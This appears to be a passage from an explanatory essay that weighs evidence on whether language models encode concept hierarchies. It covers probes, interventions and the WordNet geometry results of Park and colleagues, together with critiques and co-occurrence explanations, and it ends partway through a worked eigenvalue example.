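# What Linear Encodings of Hierarchy Show About Whether Language Models Reason Over Structured Knowledge

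## The inference from a readable hierarchy to organised knowledge

A concept hierarchy is a tree of categories linked by "is a kind of" or "is part of". For example, a dog is a kind of mammal, which is a kind of animal, and Osaka is part of Japan, which is part of Asia. The category directly above an item is its parent, and the item is that category's child. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from a very large body of writing to predict the next word of a text. Their designers don't build a tree of categories into them, but researchers have recovered such trees from the numbers the models compute internally, using very simple mathematics.

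In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) started from the numbers that a model computes for "Osaka" in the phrase "Osaka is part of". They estimated a transformation, using only weighted sums, that approximately converts these numbers into those for "Japan". Similar transformations lead from "Japan" to "Eastern Asia" and from there to "Asia". They conclude that all four models they examined encode concept hierarchies. One might infer from this that a model holds organised knowledge of the world, with Osaka under Japan and Japan under Asia, and that it reasons with this knowledge when it answers a question. Whether that inference is sound depends on what these simple methods can detect.

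### Tokens, hidden states and probes

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. In the models that Sakata and colleagues studied, each vector has between 3,000 and 5,000 numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model mixes information from earlier tokens into a token's vector and transforms the result, so "Osaka" has a different vector after "the mayor of" than after "the tennis player Naomi". A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state.

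To predict the next token, the model takes the last token's hidden state at the final layer, h, and compares it with a fixed vector for every token in its vocabulary. This fixed vector is the token's output vector (papers call it the unembedding). The comparison is an inner product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. A standard formula then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. For a token w with output vector u_w,

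P(w) = exp(h · u_w) / Σ_v exp(h · u_v),

where the sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary. If the model gives "Japan" a high probability after "Osaka is part of", the hidden state at that point has a large inner product with the output vector for "Japan". Training consists of adjusting the model's internal weights, a little at a time, so that the token that really came next in the text gets a higher probability. The procedure makes no mention of categories.

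A probe is a simple predictor that a researcher fits to a model's vectors to test what can be read from them. A linear probe computes only weighted sums, Wh + b, where h is the vector, W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. To build one for countries, a researcher collects the hidden states for a few hundred cities, labels each with its country, and adjusts W and b so that the correct country gets the largest sum as often as possible. Researchers restrict the probe to weighted sums because a more flexible predictor might work out the country from scattered clues, and its success would then reflect its own computation more than the state of the model. Information has a linear encoding if weighted sums alone can recover it. Often a single direction in the space represents a category such as "part of Japan", and this direction is called a concept vector.

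Unlike a probe, an intervention changes the model's internal vectors, and the researcher checks whether the output changes as predicted. In an example from Sakata and colleagues, the prompt is "Paris is part of". They subtract the concept vector for "part of France" from the hidden state for "Paris", add the one for "part of Germany", and count the intervention as a success if "Germany" then gets a higher probability than "France".

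### The argument step by step

Spelled out in full, the reasoning from a readable tree to a reasoning model looks like this:

1. Weighted sums applied to a model's vectors recover the parent of an item, level by level.
2. Weighted sums are too simple to supply the hierarchy themselves, so the hierarchy is in the vectors.
3. Training put it there because it helps to predict text, so the model uses it.
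4. A model that uses a hierarchy applies what holds of a category to its members, and extends what it learns about one member to the others.
5. Therefore the model holds organised knowledge and reasons with it.

The argument starts from an experimental result that anyone with access to the model can check, but its later steps are weaker. A vector may contain information as a by-product of something else. Japanese place names, for instance, have recognisable spellings, so a vector that records spelling will let a probe pick out the Japanese cities even if no later layer uses the fact that they are in Japan. Sakata and colleagues found a broadly similar gap between reading information and using it. Transformations they fitted in one domain, such as places, often picked out the right parents in another, such as people, but interventions with them mostly failed there.

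Showing that a model reasons with a hierarchy takes even more evidence than showing that it uses one. If an intervention on the vector for "Osaka" reliably changes the model's answer to "Osaka is part of", then the model uses the country information in that vector to complete the sentence, but it may not use it for anything else. If told that Japan has abolished its sales tax, the same model might still describe shops in Osaka as charging it.

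The argument conflates three claims that need separate evidence: that a hierarchy can be read out of the vectors, that the model's output depends on that hierarchy, and that the model draws conclusions about one item from what it has learned about related items. A successful probe supports only the first claim. Interventions can support the second, and only the model's answers about new facts can test the third.

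### What separate links and similar words can explain

A more modest account also fits these findings. The training text of a large model contains many phrases like "Osaka, Japan" and many sentences that call Japan an Asian country. A model could store a link from Osaka to Japan, another from Japan to Asia, and perhaps one from Osaka straight to Asia, without connecting the three. Each link would be a memorised association, which the model can recall but which does not by itself support any other conclusion. This model would answer every ordinary question about where Osaka is. But if someone retrained it to place Japan in Oceania, it would still place Osaka in Asia.

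The other half of this account is that words with similar co-occurrence patterns, meaning they appear near the same other words, tend to get similar vectors. Osaka and Kyoto both appear near "prefecture" and "yen", while Lyon and Marseille do not. The vectors for Japanese cities therefore form a cluster, which is probably closer to the cluster for Korean cities than to the one for French cities. Nested clusters like these look like a tree in a plot. But on this account, the model has no place where it stores facts about Japan that its representation of Osaka could inherit.

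The clustering of similar cities' vectors can explain a surprising amount of the evidence. A probe that was not trained on Kobe will still classify it correctly, since its vector lies among those of other Japanese cities. Clustering can also explain a successful intervention. If researchers move the vector for Paris into the region where German cities lie, the model will complete the sentence as it does for German cities.

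Telling the accounts apart requires looking at what happens to new information. Psychologists have a well-known test of this that uses property induction, which means extending a property learned for one item to others according to the categories they share. *Category-based induction* (Osherson, Wilkie and colleagues, 1990) studied arguments that carry a property from one natural category to another, such as "Grizzly bears love onions. Therefore, all bears love onions." It counted an argument as strong to the extent that people who believe the premise come to believe the conclusion. *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026) repeats an example that it credits to this work, in which people who hear that robins have sesamoid bones readily extend the property to sparrows but are much less willing to extend it to whales. Few people remember anything about the sesamoid bones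 of sparrows, so they have to go by what robins and sparrows have in common.

If a model stores isolated links, the new fact about robins should not change its answers about sparrows or whales. If it places robins and sparrows under a common category, it should extend the fact to sparrows first. But a model with no categories should do the same if its vectors for the two birds are similar, because any weight change that affects "robin" will also affect "sparrow" to some degree. Extending the fact to sparrows is therefore evidence against isolated links, but it does not show whether similarity or category membership was the cause.

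Testing whether a model follows categories or similarity requires a case where the two conflict. Descriptions of whales and sharks share many words (fins, oceans, swimming), but whales are mammals, like cows and bats. A model that follows categories should extend a new fact about whale anatomy to cows more readily than to sharks. A defender of the similarity account can answer that descriptions of whales and cows also share words, such as milk and lungs, and that this is the similarity that matters for anatomy. The answer has some force, and it shows how hard it is to distinguish a category from the right kind of similarity, a difficulty psychologists also met when studying people.

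### The earlier dispute about human memory

In 1969 Allan Collins and Ross Quillian proposed that people keep categories in a network of "is a" links, such as "a canary is a bird" and "a bird is an animal". The network stores each property once, at the highest category it applies to, so singing is stored with canaries and having skin with animals. This saves space and allows inheritance, so that anything a person learns about birds applies at once to every kind of bird. To confirm that a canary has skin, a person has to climb from canary to bird to animal, which should take longer than confirming that a canary can sing. Rogers and McClelland (2003) recount in *Semantic Cognition* that people in the first experiments did take longer.

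Later experiments gave the theory less support. The delay could vanish once researchers controlled for how typical or frequent a property was. People were also quicker to confirm that a chicken is an animal than that it is a bird, which should not happen in a network where the path from chicken to animal runs through bird.

Rogers and McClelland defend an alternative without such a network of links. They build on a small artificial neural network designed by the psychologist David Rumelhart. Given an item and a relation, such as "canary" and "can", it has to produce the right completions, in this case "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing". Its weights start small and random, and training adjusts them slightly after each example. The trained network represents the tree only through degrees of similarity between its internal patterns. The patterns for canary and robin resemble each other, both differ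 from the pattern for salmon, and all three differ more from the pattern for oak.

Rumelhart then taught the network only that a sparrow is a bird, an animal and a living thing, changing only the connections leading out of the new "sparrow" unit. When he tested what the network had learned about what a sparrow has and can do, it produced wings, feathers and flying. Properties that differed among the known birds came out at intermediate strength. The network thus produced the kind of inheritance Collins and Quillian wanted by using similarity, without stored links between categories. Present-day language models are far larger and built differently, but they also learn through small weight adjustments, so the lack of a tree of explicit links would not by itself show that they lack organised knowledge.

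Experiments with people suggest the same thing. In *Semantic Memory Redux*, Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic taught volunteers hierarchies of invented categories, so the volunteers could not rely on familiar facts. In three of the four experiments, which used coloured shapes, artificial bugs and a tree of made-up categories, response times did not follow the pattern expected if people climb a hierarchy step by step. That pattern appeared only in the fourth experiment, where the volunteers had memorised the hierarchy as pairs of names. The researchers conclude that people can store a hierarchy and draw inferences through it, but find this difficult and avoid it when they can.

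The volunteers who reasoned through the tree were the ones who had learned its links by rote, so memorisation and organised knowledge are compatible. Murphy and colleagues also suggest that people ordinarily remember some facts and infer others. Someone who knows a lot about killer whales may remember that they breathe air, but most people would have to infer the same about robins, because almost nobody has memorised it. A language model could likewise have memorised "Osaka is in Asia" and still be able to work out the continent of a town that appeared only once in its training data, in a sentence that names the country.

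It is therefore sensible to call knowledge organised when learning something about one item changes, in the right way, what the model concludes about others. Both links learned as pairs and overlapping vectors can meet that standard.

### Four questions for the evidence

The following tests apply to any claim to have found a hierarchy in a model. They are ordered roughly by how much passing each one would establish.

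The readout should be tested on held-out members, meaning items that played no part in fitting the probe or the concept vector. With 4,000 numbers per city and only 300 cities, a linear probe can almost always reproduce any assignment of cities to countries, even a random one, so its score on the cities used for fitting is nearly useless. At a minimum, some cities should be left out of the fitting. Sakata and colleagues went further and left out whole branches of the tree. For places, they fitted their transformations on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa.

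A common clustering program will draw a tree for any set of points, even random ones, because it merges the two closest points, replaces them with their average, and repeats until one point remains. Researchers therefore need a comparison in which no hierarchy should appear, such as shuffled labels, arbitrary categories, or the same model before it learned the relevant facts. Sobotka and colleagues used the last of these, adding statements about invented entities to a model's training text and applying the same clustering method before and after training. The method recovered the intended tree only after the training.

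Testing whether the model's output depends on the encoded hierarchy requires an intervention. A large enough change to a hidden state will disturb almost any answer, so the answer has to change in the way the hierarchy predicts, and an equally large change in a random direction should not have the same effect. It also helps to test facts beyond the edited link. If a researcher edits the hidden state to move Osaka from Japan to Brazil, and the model changes the country but still says that people there speak Japanese, the intervention has changed one association without changing the rest.

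The hardest test to run is whether the encoded hierarchy supports conclusions absent from the training text. A correct answer doesn't show whether the model remembered or inferred it, and the training text of a large model may well contain the sentence in question. Invented words avoid this problem. Murphy and colleagues imagine a friend who acquires a "muffelet", a new kind of dog. Anyone who hears this will expect it to have four legs and probably to bark, though they have never read about muffelets. Sobotka and colleagues ran a comparable test by training models to associate a made-up property with one made-up entity, but not with a sibling in the same category. The models then gave that property a higher probability for the sibling than they gave to properties they had learned for entities in other categories. They could not have copied this answer from their training text, though philosophers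 may still dispute whether it counts as understanding.

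## WordNet categories in output vectors, and the same geometry from arbitrary categories

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) predicted mathematically that if a model's vectors reflect a concept hierarchy, the vector for a parent category should be perpendicular to the difference between it and a child category's vector. They tested this in two language models, using more than 900 categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. An article in the blog track of ICLR 2025, the machine-learning conference where the paper appeared, objected that categories of randomly chosen words have the same geometry.

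### Why the angles need a convention

The work concerns only the last step of a model's computation, where the inner product of the final hidden state h with a token's output vector u_w gives the token's score. For any two tokens, the probability formula reduces to

log [P(dog) / P(fern)] = h · (u_dog − u_fern).

The left side is the log-odds of "dog" over "fern". Adding a vector v to h changes these log-odds by v · (u_dog − u_fern), regardless of the text.

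The model's predictions don't determine the angles between output vectors. For example, the output vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart. Doubling the first coordinate of both gives (2, 0) and (2, 1), which are about 27 degrees apart, but if we also halve the first coordinate of h, every inner product and every prediction stays the same. Adding one fixed vector to all the output vectors can also change the angles without changing the predictions, because it shifts every token's score by the same amount. A claim about right angles therefore needs a convention for measuring angles.

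Park and colleagues take their convention from an earlier paper by the same group. Some concepts can vary independently: a sentence can be about a man or a woman, and it can be in English or French, in any combination. The earlier paper proposed measuring angles so that the directions for such concepts are perpendicular, and called the resulting measure a causal inner product. In practice they estimate it by whitening the output vectors, which means rescaling them to remove the correlations between their coordinates and give each coordinate the same variance:

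g_w = Cov(u)^(−1/2) (u_w − mean(u)).

The mean and the covariance Cov(u) weight every token in the vocabulary equally. A matching change to h leaves the predictions unchanged. From here on, h means this adjusted vector, and all angles are between whitened vectors. Angles are usually summarized by their cosines, which are 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones.

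When Park and colleagues subtracted the mean without whitening, the cosines that their theory predicts to be zero were not close to zero.

### What a vector for "animal" has to do

If adding the vector v_animal to h makes animal words more probable, Park and colleagues require that it do nothing else. For example, it must not change the language of the output or the odds between one kind of animal and another. A vector that favoured birds over mammals as well as animals over plants would represent a mixture of "animal" and "bird".

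This requirement is strict. Adding v_animal changes the log-odds of "dog" over "cat" by v_animal · (g_dog − g_cat), so that quantity has to be zero. The two words must have the same inner product with v_animal, and so must every other pair of animal words. The same reasoning applies to any two words that are not about animals. With a suitable choice of zero point,

v_animal · g_w = c if w is an animal word, and 0 if it is not,

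where c is a positive constant. "Cat" is then exactly as much an animal as "dog" is. Park and colleagues don't expect training to produce such exact vectors. They expect the inner products to scatter around the two values, with a spread that is small compared with the gap between them.

The equation also lets them give the concept vector a length, which they need to subtract one concept vector from another. They choose the length so that c equals |v_animal|², the squared length of the vector. A word's score for the category is its inner product with v_animal divided by |v_animal|², which is then 1 for an animal word and 0 for any other.

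### Why parent and child meet at a right angle

The theorem states that if such vectors exist for a parent and its child, then

v_animal · (v_mammal − v_animal) = 0.

To prove that v_mammal − v_animal is perpendicular to v_animal, Park and colleagues work out what happens when this difference is added to h. Its inner product has one value for all mammal words, another for all other animal words, and is zero for words that are not about animals. Adding it therefore changes the odds between mammals and other animals but not the odds within either group, so it represents the choice "mammal or some other animal". Adding v_animal must not affect this choice, which makes the two directions perpendicular under the causal inner product.

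The theorem can also be derived more simply than in the paper's proof. Suppose v_mammal is the average of the vectors of all mammal words. Every mammal is an animal, so each of these vectors has inner product |v_animal|² with v_animal, and so does their average. This gives v_animal · v_mammal = |v_animal|², which is the theorem with its terms rearranged. The derivation requires only that one set of words lies inside another and that every word in the smaller set has this inner product with the larger set's vector, so it doesn't depend on what the words mean.

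In a small example, "animal" could be (3, 0, 0), "mammal" (3, 2, 0) and "bird" (3, −1, 2). The differences from "animal" are (0, 2, 0) and (0, −1, 2), both perpendicular to (3, 0, 0). The difference between "mammal" and "bird" is too, so a push towards "animal" doesn't favour either. With a fourth dimension, the step from "mammal" to "dog" could be perpendicular to both "animal" and the step from "animal" to "mammal", so that each level of the hierarchy adds a new direction.

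Park and colleagues also represent a set of alternatives, such as {mammal, bird, fish}, as a polytope (the generalization of a polygon to any number of dimensions) whose corners are the alternatives' concept vectors. They prove that this polytope is a simplex if a model can give the alternatives any mix of probabilities. The simplex is a triangle for three alternatives, a tetrahedron for four, and so on.

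### The tests on WordNet

WordNet groups words into sets of synonyms and links each set to a broader one, so "dog" belongs to both "mammal" and "animal". Park and colleagues added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms, then kept every category with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma 2B, a small Google language model. That left 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories. The model's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, each with an output vector of 2,048 numbers.

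For each category, the researchers looked for a direction along which its words have nearly equal scores, well away from zero. They used a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for separating groups of points with weighted sums. A plain average of the words' vectors would also work, but the scores would vary more.

Park and colleagues fitted each concept vector on 70% of the category's words, which could be as few as 35, and scored the held-out 30%. For most categories the held-out words scored close to 1 on average, as predicted, and random words scored close to 0. As a control, they shuffled the output vectors among the tokens, so that "dog" might receive the vector of "Thursday", and repeated the procedure, and the held-out words scored close to 0.

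In Gemma, categories that are close in WordNet tend to have similar concept vectors. This includes siblings such as "mammal" and "bird", which share a parent but have no words in common. After shuffling, a category's vector was still similar to those of its parents and grandparents, because those categories include its words, but the vectors of siblings became nearly perpendicular.

The predicted right angle also appeared. Across the noun categories, the cosine between a parent's vector and the child-minus-parent difference was close to 0, but it was far from 0 when a random category replaced the parent. Shuffled output vectors also gave a cosine close to 0, which Park and colleagues traced to the words that parent and child categories share. They reduced this overlap by sampling 70% of the words separately for each category, so that many of the words used for "mammal" were not used for "animal".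 The cosine then stayed close to 0 for the real vectors but not for the shuffled ones, where they describe a value of −0.2 as far from trivial in so many dimensions. Results were similar for verbs in Gemma and for nouns in LLaMA-3-8B, a larger model from Meta.

Finally, they added the vector for a contrast between two parents to h and calculated how the log-odds changed for that parent contrast and for a contrast between two children. The table gives the mean change and standard deviation over all pairs of words.

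| Vector added | Change in the parent contrast | Child contrast | Change in the child contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

A change of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal word over a plant word by about 170, while the average effect on mammals against reptiles is almost zero. But for a mammal-reptile pair one standard deviation from that average, adding the vector multiplies or divides the odds by more than three, so it does favour some mammals over some reptiles.

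This is a weaker test than the interventions on hidden states described earlier. The change in log-odds is the inner product of the added vector with the difference between two output vectors, so it is the same for every text and can be computed without giving the model any text. Park and colleagues also used all the words in each category to fit these vectors, with none held out. The figures describe the final scoring step and do not show whether the earlier layers ever produce a hidden state that uses these directions.

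### Emotions, nonsense and untrained vectors

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues raise the objection in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. They ran the original code on material where they think the pattern should not appear.

One set of words consisted of emotions, grouped under headings such as joy, sadness, anger and fear. Golechha and colleagues expected the vectors for joy and sadness to point in roughly opposite directions, but they were nearly perpendicular, in a plot much like the one for animals. The other set had five categories deliberately made up of unrelated words, about a hundred in each, such as "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". These categories also produced right angles and polytopes. The animal categories still produced them when Golechha and colleagues replaced Gemma's output vectors with random, untrained ones, so the pattern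 can't be evidence of what the model learned.

The abstract of *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* calls the results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". To see why, take two vectors of length one that point in random directions in n dimensions. Their cosine is a sum of n products, one for each coordinate. Each product is typically about 1/n in size and is as likely to be negative as positive, so most of the sum cancels out. What remains has a standard deviation of

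√n × (1/n) = 1/√n.

The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√n. In a plane (n = 2), this is 0.71, and two random directions can easily be close together. For Gemma 2B (n = 2,048), it is 0.022, so two random directions are usually within a degree or two of a right angle, and a researcher learns very little from a cosine near zero.

Whitening strengthens the effect because it removes the correlations that make output vectors point in similar directions. If a vocabulary has no more tokens than dimensions, whitening can make all the token vectors perpendicular. This is impossible for Gemma, which has about 125 times as many tokens as dimensions. But if the whitened vectors all have the same length, the average squared cosine over all pairs of tokens (counting each token's pair with itself) is exactly 1/n, where n is the number of dimensions,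 as it would be for random directions. This follows from the definition of whitening and is true of any vocabulary, trained or not, so meaning can only affect which pairs depart from the average.

Golechha and colleagues also point to a gap in the definition of the causal inner product. The definition requires independent concepts to be perpendicular but allows related concepts to be perpendicular too, so an inner product that makes nearly all concepts perpendicular would satisfy it.

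Polytopes are even easier to obtain. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane. In 2,048 dimensions, a handful of random points will almost always form a simplex. The theory of Park and colleagues predicts something more specific, that the words of each category gather at its corner. But they plotted the same words they had used for fitting, and fitting pulls words towards their corners whether or not the words have anything in common.

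### Six tokens and two made-up categories

Random directions are only part of the explanation. The vectors for "animal" and "mammal minus animal" also depend on each other because they are computed from the same words. Golechha and colleagues show the effect of this dependence using a vocabulary of six tokens, a to f. They take the six vectors to be perpendicular after whitening, and each can have length one. They then group the tokens arbitrarily under meaningless names: a, b and c are "bleggs", and d, e and f are "rubes". Among the bleggs, a is a "lant", b a "nant" and c a "blip".

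They represent a category by the sum of its tokens, so that blegg = a + b + c. With sums, though, the inner product of blegg with lant − blegg is 1 − 3 = −2, so the parent is not perpendicular to the difference, as they claim it is. The example works if averages replace the sums. The calculations that follow use averages and are not in their article:

blegg = (a + b + c)/3, rube = (d + e + f)/3, lant = a.

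The inner product of blegg with lant is 1/3, and that of blegg with itself is also 1/3. Therefore

blegg · (lant − blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0,

and the made-up hierarchy has exactly the right angle that the theorem predicts. Park and colleagues reach the same conclusion in an appendix to their revised paper, for a child category of any size inside a larger parent. Their own example is a child with the members "dog", "sandwich" and "running", whose parent also contains "France", "scientist" and "diamond".

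The contrast between two parents behaves as it did in the table for Gemma. Adding blegg − rube to h raises the log-odds of a over d by 2/3 and leaves the odds of a over b unchanged. So a large change in the odds between children of different parents, with no change between children of the same parent, looks like evidence of a hierarchy but also occurs when the hierarchy is arbitrary.

Replacing the true parent by a wrong one does not expose the made-up categories either. If rube takes the place of blegg, the inner product is rube · (lant − rube) = 0 − 1/3 = −1/3. The vector rube has length 1/√3, and lant − rube has length 2/√3, so the cosine is

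(−1/3) / (1/√3 × 2/√3) = −0.5.

That is far from zero, as Park and colleagues also found for randomly chosen parents in WordNet. The wrong parent appears twice in the calculation, and subtracting an unrelated vector from lant leaves a difference that points partly away from that vector, so the cosine is negative. The control rules out the possibility that every pair of vectors in the space is perpendicular, but an arbitrary hierarchy still passes it.

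The result changes when a word is left out of the fit. If the category "blegg" is fit on a and b alone, its vector is (a + b)/2. Then a and b each score 1, but c, which is also a blegg, scores 0, as the rubes do, because nothing about a and b indicates that c belongs with them. In Gemma, by contrast, held-out mammals score close to 1.

| Test | Made-up categories over six perpendicular tokens | WordNet nouns in Gemma 2B |
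|---|---|---|
| Cosine of parent with child minus parent | 0 | close to 0 |
| The same with a wrong parent | −0.5 | far from 0 |
| Cosine between siblings | 0 | higher for closer categories |
| Score of a member left out of fitting | 0 | close to 1 on average |

The two cases also differ in the cosine between siblings, which the theorem does not predict. Lant and nant each consist of blegg plus a perpendicular part, but the cosine between them is 0 because the perpendicular parts cancel the shared part's contribution. This contradicts Park and colleagues' argument that a shared parent implies substantial similarity between siblings. The similarity between "mammal" and "bird" in Gemma is therefore an additional finding about the model.

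### The reply, and how much of the result remains

Park and colleagues replied to an early form of the objection. They accepted that their first experiments had too few baselines and pointed to the controls in the revised paper, including the wrong parents and the shuffled vectors. They also defended their theory on the emotions, arguing that the critics' plot could not show the angle between joy and sadness because it placed joy words in the plane of the vectors for "sadness" and "emotion" without estimating a vector for "joy". They added that some contexts should make both joy words and sadness words more likely, since a sentence like "At the wedding she felt a mixture of" could well continue with either.

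This defence is reasonable but limited. In the theory, a sadness word is not about joy, so it should score 0 for joy, as "table" does. Subtracting the joy vector from h would then make joy words less likely without making sadness words more likely. Golechha and colleagues rightly regard this as a drawback for anyone who wants to steer a model in both directions along one line, but it does not contradict the theorem. The nonsense categories and the untrained vectors are the more serious part of the objection.

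Against those, the reply rests mainly on the control that uses a separate 70% of the words for each category. Real categories keep the right angle under this control, and shuffled ones lose it. The six-token arithmetic, extended to larger categories, explains the size of the difference. Suppose again that all token vectors are perpendicular and equally long, and that concept vectors are averages. If the parent has r times as many words as the child, and a fraction p of each is chosen separately, the expected inner products give a cosine of about

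−(1 − p) / √(r + 1 − 2p).

With p = 0.7, this is −0.24 when the parent is twice as large as the child and −0.19 when it is three times as large. (This calculation, too, is in neither paper.) So perpendicular, meaningless vectors would give about the −0.2 that Park and colleagues mention, even though its magnitude is nine times the standard deviation for random directions in 2,048 dimensions.

The real vectors stay near 0, and this needs an explanation. In the shuffled case, about 30% of the child's words were left out of the parent's sample and score 0 for the parent, which moves the angle away from 90 degrees. In Gemma, the animal words left out of the fitting score about as high for "animal" as the fitted ones, so the angle does not shift in this way. The control on right angles thus measures the same thing as the simpler test on held-out words. Once all members of a category score about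 1, including those not used for fitting, the right angle follows from the arithmetic of averages.

The right angles are therefore poor evidence for a learned hierarchy, and the claim that the results are trivial is correct for them and for the polytopes. The results on held-out words and similar siblings are not trivial, because with random output vectors an unseen mammal does not fall with the other mammals, and mammals are not nearer to birds than to furniture. These two results show that training arranged the output vectors partly by category.

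However, spelling variants may inflate the scores on held-out words. Park and colleagues added plurals and capitalised forms to each category before dividing its words, and the procedure they describe does not keep the forms of one word together. "Dogs" may therefore be held out while "dog" and "Dog" are used for fitting. If all four forms of a noun are in the vocabulary and one is held out, the chance that the other three are also held out is only about 0.3³, or 3%. The fitted words would nearly always include another form of the held-out word, so even a nonsense category that contained "toaster", "toasters" and "Toaster" could score fairly well. Shuffling does not control for this, because it gives unrelated vectors to the forms of the same word. Keeping all forms of a word together when dividing the categories, and including nonsense categories with all their forms, would show how much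 of the score depends on spelling variants. This problem is less likely to affect the similarity between siblings, since "mammal" and "bird" have few word forms in common.

A cluster of similar vectors is enough to give held-out members a score of 1, as with Kobe and the other Japanese cities, so that score doesn't show that the category belongs to a tree either. For example, a vector fitted on some of the words "leash", "kennel", "vet" and "puppy" would probably give a high score to the others, although they are not kinds of the same thing. Word statistics may be enough to produce such clusters. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives hierarchical geometry from these statistics without requiring exactly perpendicular concept directions.

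### Single tokens at the last step

Each category in these experiments is a set of single tokens. A word that the model splits into pieces has no single output vector, so it cannot be a member. This excludes most names of people and many names of places. For example, Sakata and colleagues note that "Babe Ruth" cannot appear under "baseball player". Golechha and colleagues add that some concepts of interest have no evident word list. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is a property of a whole answer, and no set of next tokens corresponds to it.

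The method also covers only the output layer. Whitening works there because the inner products of the output vectors with the final hidden state determine the predictions. Park and colleagues leave open how to measure angles in earlier layers. The later study *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) also works with the output layer and leaves intermediate layers to future research.

Output vectors are also the same in every context. If a prompt describes an imaginary world in which whales are fish, neither the output vector for "whale" nor its score for "mammal" changes. Any inference from the prompt has to happen in the hidden states, before the output vectors convert the last hidden state into probabilities. Similar output vectors for "whale" and "cow" might help a model extend a fact from one animal to the other during training, but these experiments did not teach the models any new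 facts, so they can't show whether this happens.

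## The same category geometry predicted from word co-occurrence

The objection that the right angles are trivial does not apply to two findings about Gemma's output vectors: the high scores of held-out words and the similarity between sibling categories. Andres Nava and Matthieu Wyart offer an explanation for both in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. Words for closely related categories appear near each other more often than by chance, and Nava and Wyart argue that compressing co-occurrence counts into vectors is enough to arrange them in a tree-like structure.

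### From counts to vectors

Nava and Wyart reduced English Wikipedia to the words that WordNet lists as nouns, and counted how often each pair occurs within 16 places of each other, giving closer pairs more weight. Let P_ij be the share of the total count that belongs to the words i and j, and P_i the share for word i with any partner. If words were scattered at random, P_ij would equal P_i P_j. The normalised co-occurrence matrix compares the two:

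M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½ (P_ij + P_i P_j)].

An entry is 0 for a pair of words that co-occurs exactly as often as chance predicts, 0.67 for a pair that co-occurs twice as often, and −2 for a pair that never co-occurs. Entries can't exceed 2. Without the comparison to chance, a common word such as "animal" would seem related to many unrelated words just because it appears often.

The program word2vec, released in 2013, learns one fixed vector per word by pulling together the vectors of words that occur near each other and pushing apart those of unrelated words. It has no stack of layers and doesn't use context to interpret a word, so its vectors can reflect only the pair counts. That makes it a useful comparison for language models. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, review an earlier result that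 training word2vec is approximately the same as choosing vectors w_i that minimise

Σ (w_i · w_j − M_ij)²,

where the sum runs over all pairs of words. The inner product of two words' vectors should thus come as close as possible to their entry in M.

With many more words than coordinates, the vectors can't match every entry, and the best compromise uses the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector assigns a number φ(i) to each word so that multiplying the list by M only rescales it:

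Σ_j M_ij φ(j) = λ φ(i).

The factor λ is the eigenvalue, and each entry of M, for words i and j, is the sum of λ φ(i) φ(j) over all eigenvectors. Keeping the d eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues gives the smallest error for vectors with d coordinates. Coordinate k of word i is √λ_k φ_k(i), so eigenvectors with larger eigenvalues spread the words out more.

About half the patterns in Wikipedia's matrix have negative eigenvalues, and inner products can't reproduce them. Nava and Wyart checked that the regularity they rely on remains without these patterns. They calculated their vectors directly from the eigenvectors rather than by running word2vec, and kept 2,048 coordinates to match Gemma 2B.

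### How fast co-occurrence falls with distance

The theory assumes that M_ij depends only on the number of links between the two words in WordNet, apart from random fluctuations. To test this, Nava and Wyart built a tree with one word per category. They kept only words that are single tokens in Gemma, matched each to one meaning, and gave every category a single parent, which left 11,735 words. Because each category has only one word form, the plurals and capitalised forms that may have inflated Park and colleagues' scores can't affect these tests.

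On average, the entries of M fall roughly exponentially with the number of links d:

f(d) = 1.967 exp(−1.235 d).

Each extra link reduces the value to about 29% of the previous one. The last column of the table converts f(d) back into a ratio to chance, a calculation that is not in the paper. The word pairs only illustrate the distances.

| Links | Example | f(d) | Co-occurrence relative to chance |
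|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bird, animal | 0.572 | 1.80 |
| 2 | bird, fish | 0.166 | 1.18 |
| 3 | bird, plant | 0.048 | 1.05 |
| 4 | bird, flower | 0.014 | 1.01 |

Nearly all of the signal comes from a word's closest relatives. The function gives "bird" and "fish" the same value as "bird" and "organism", because both pairs are two links apart. It describes averages, so a particular pair of siblings may co-occur far more or less often than 1.18 times chance.

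### The eigenvalues of a seven-word tree

Nava and Wyart prove results for the case where M_ij depends only on distance in a regular tree. Their example tree has "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, "flower" and "tree" under "plant", and "bird" and "fish" under "animal". The eigenvalues below are not in the paper, but follow from applying the fitted f(d) to this tree.

Give "flower" the value 1, "tree" the value −1 and every other word 0. Each of the other words is equally far from "flower" and "tree", so when M multiplies this list, the two contributions cancel there. At "flower" the result is f(0) − f(2), and at "tree" it is the negative of that. The list is therefore an eigenvector, with eigenvalue

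1.967 − 0.166 = 1.80.

The contrast between "bird" and "fish" has the same eigenvalue.

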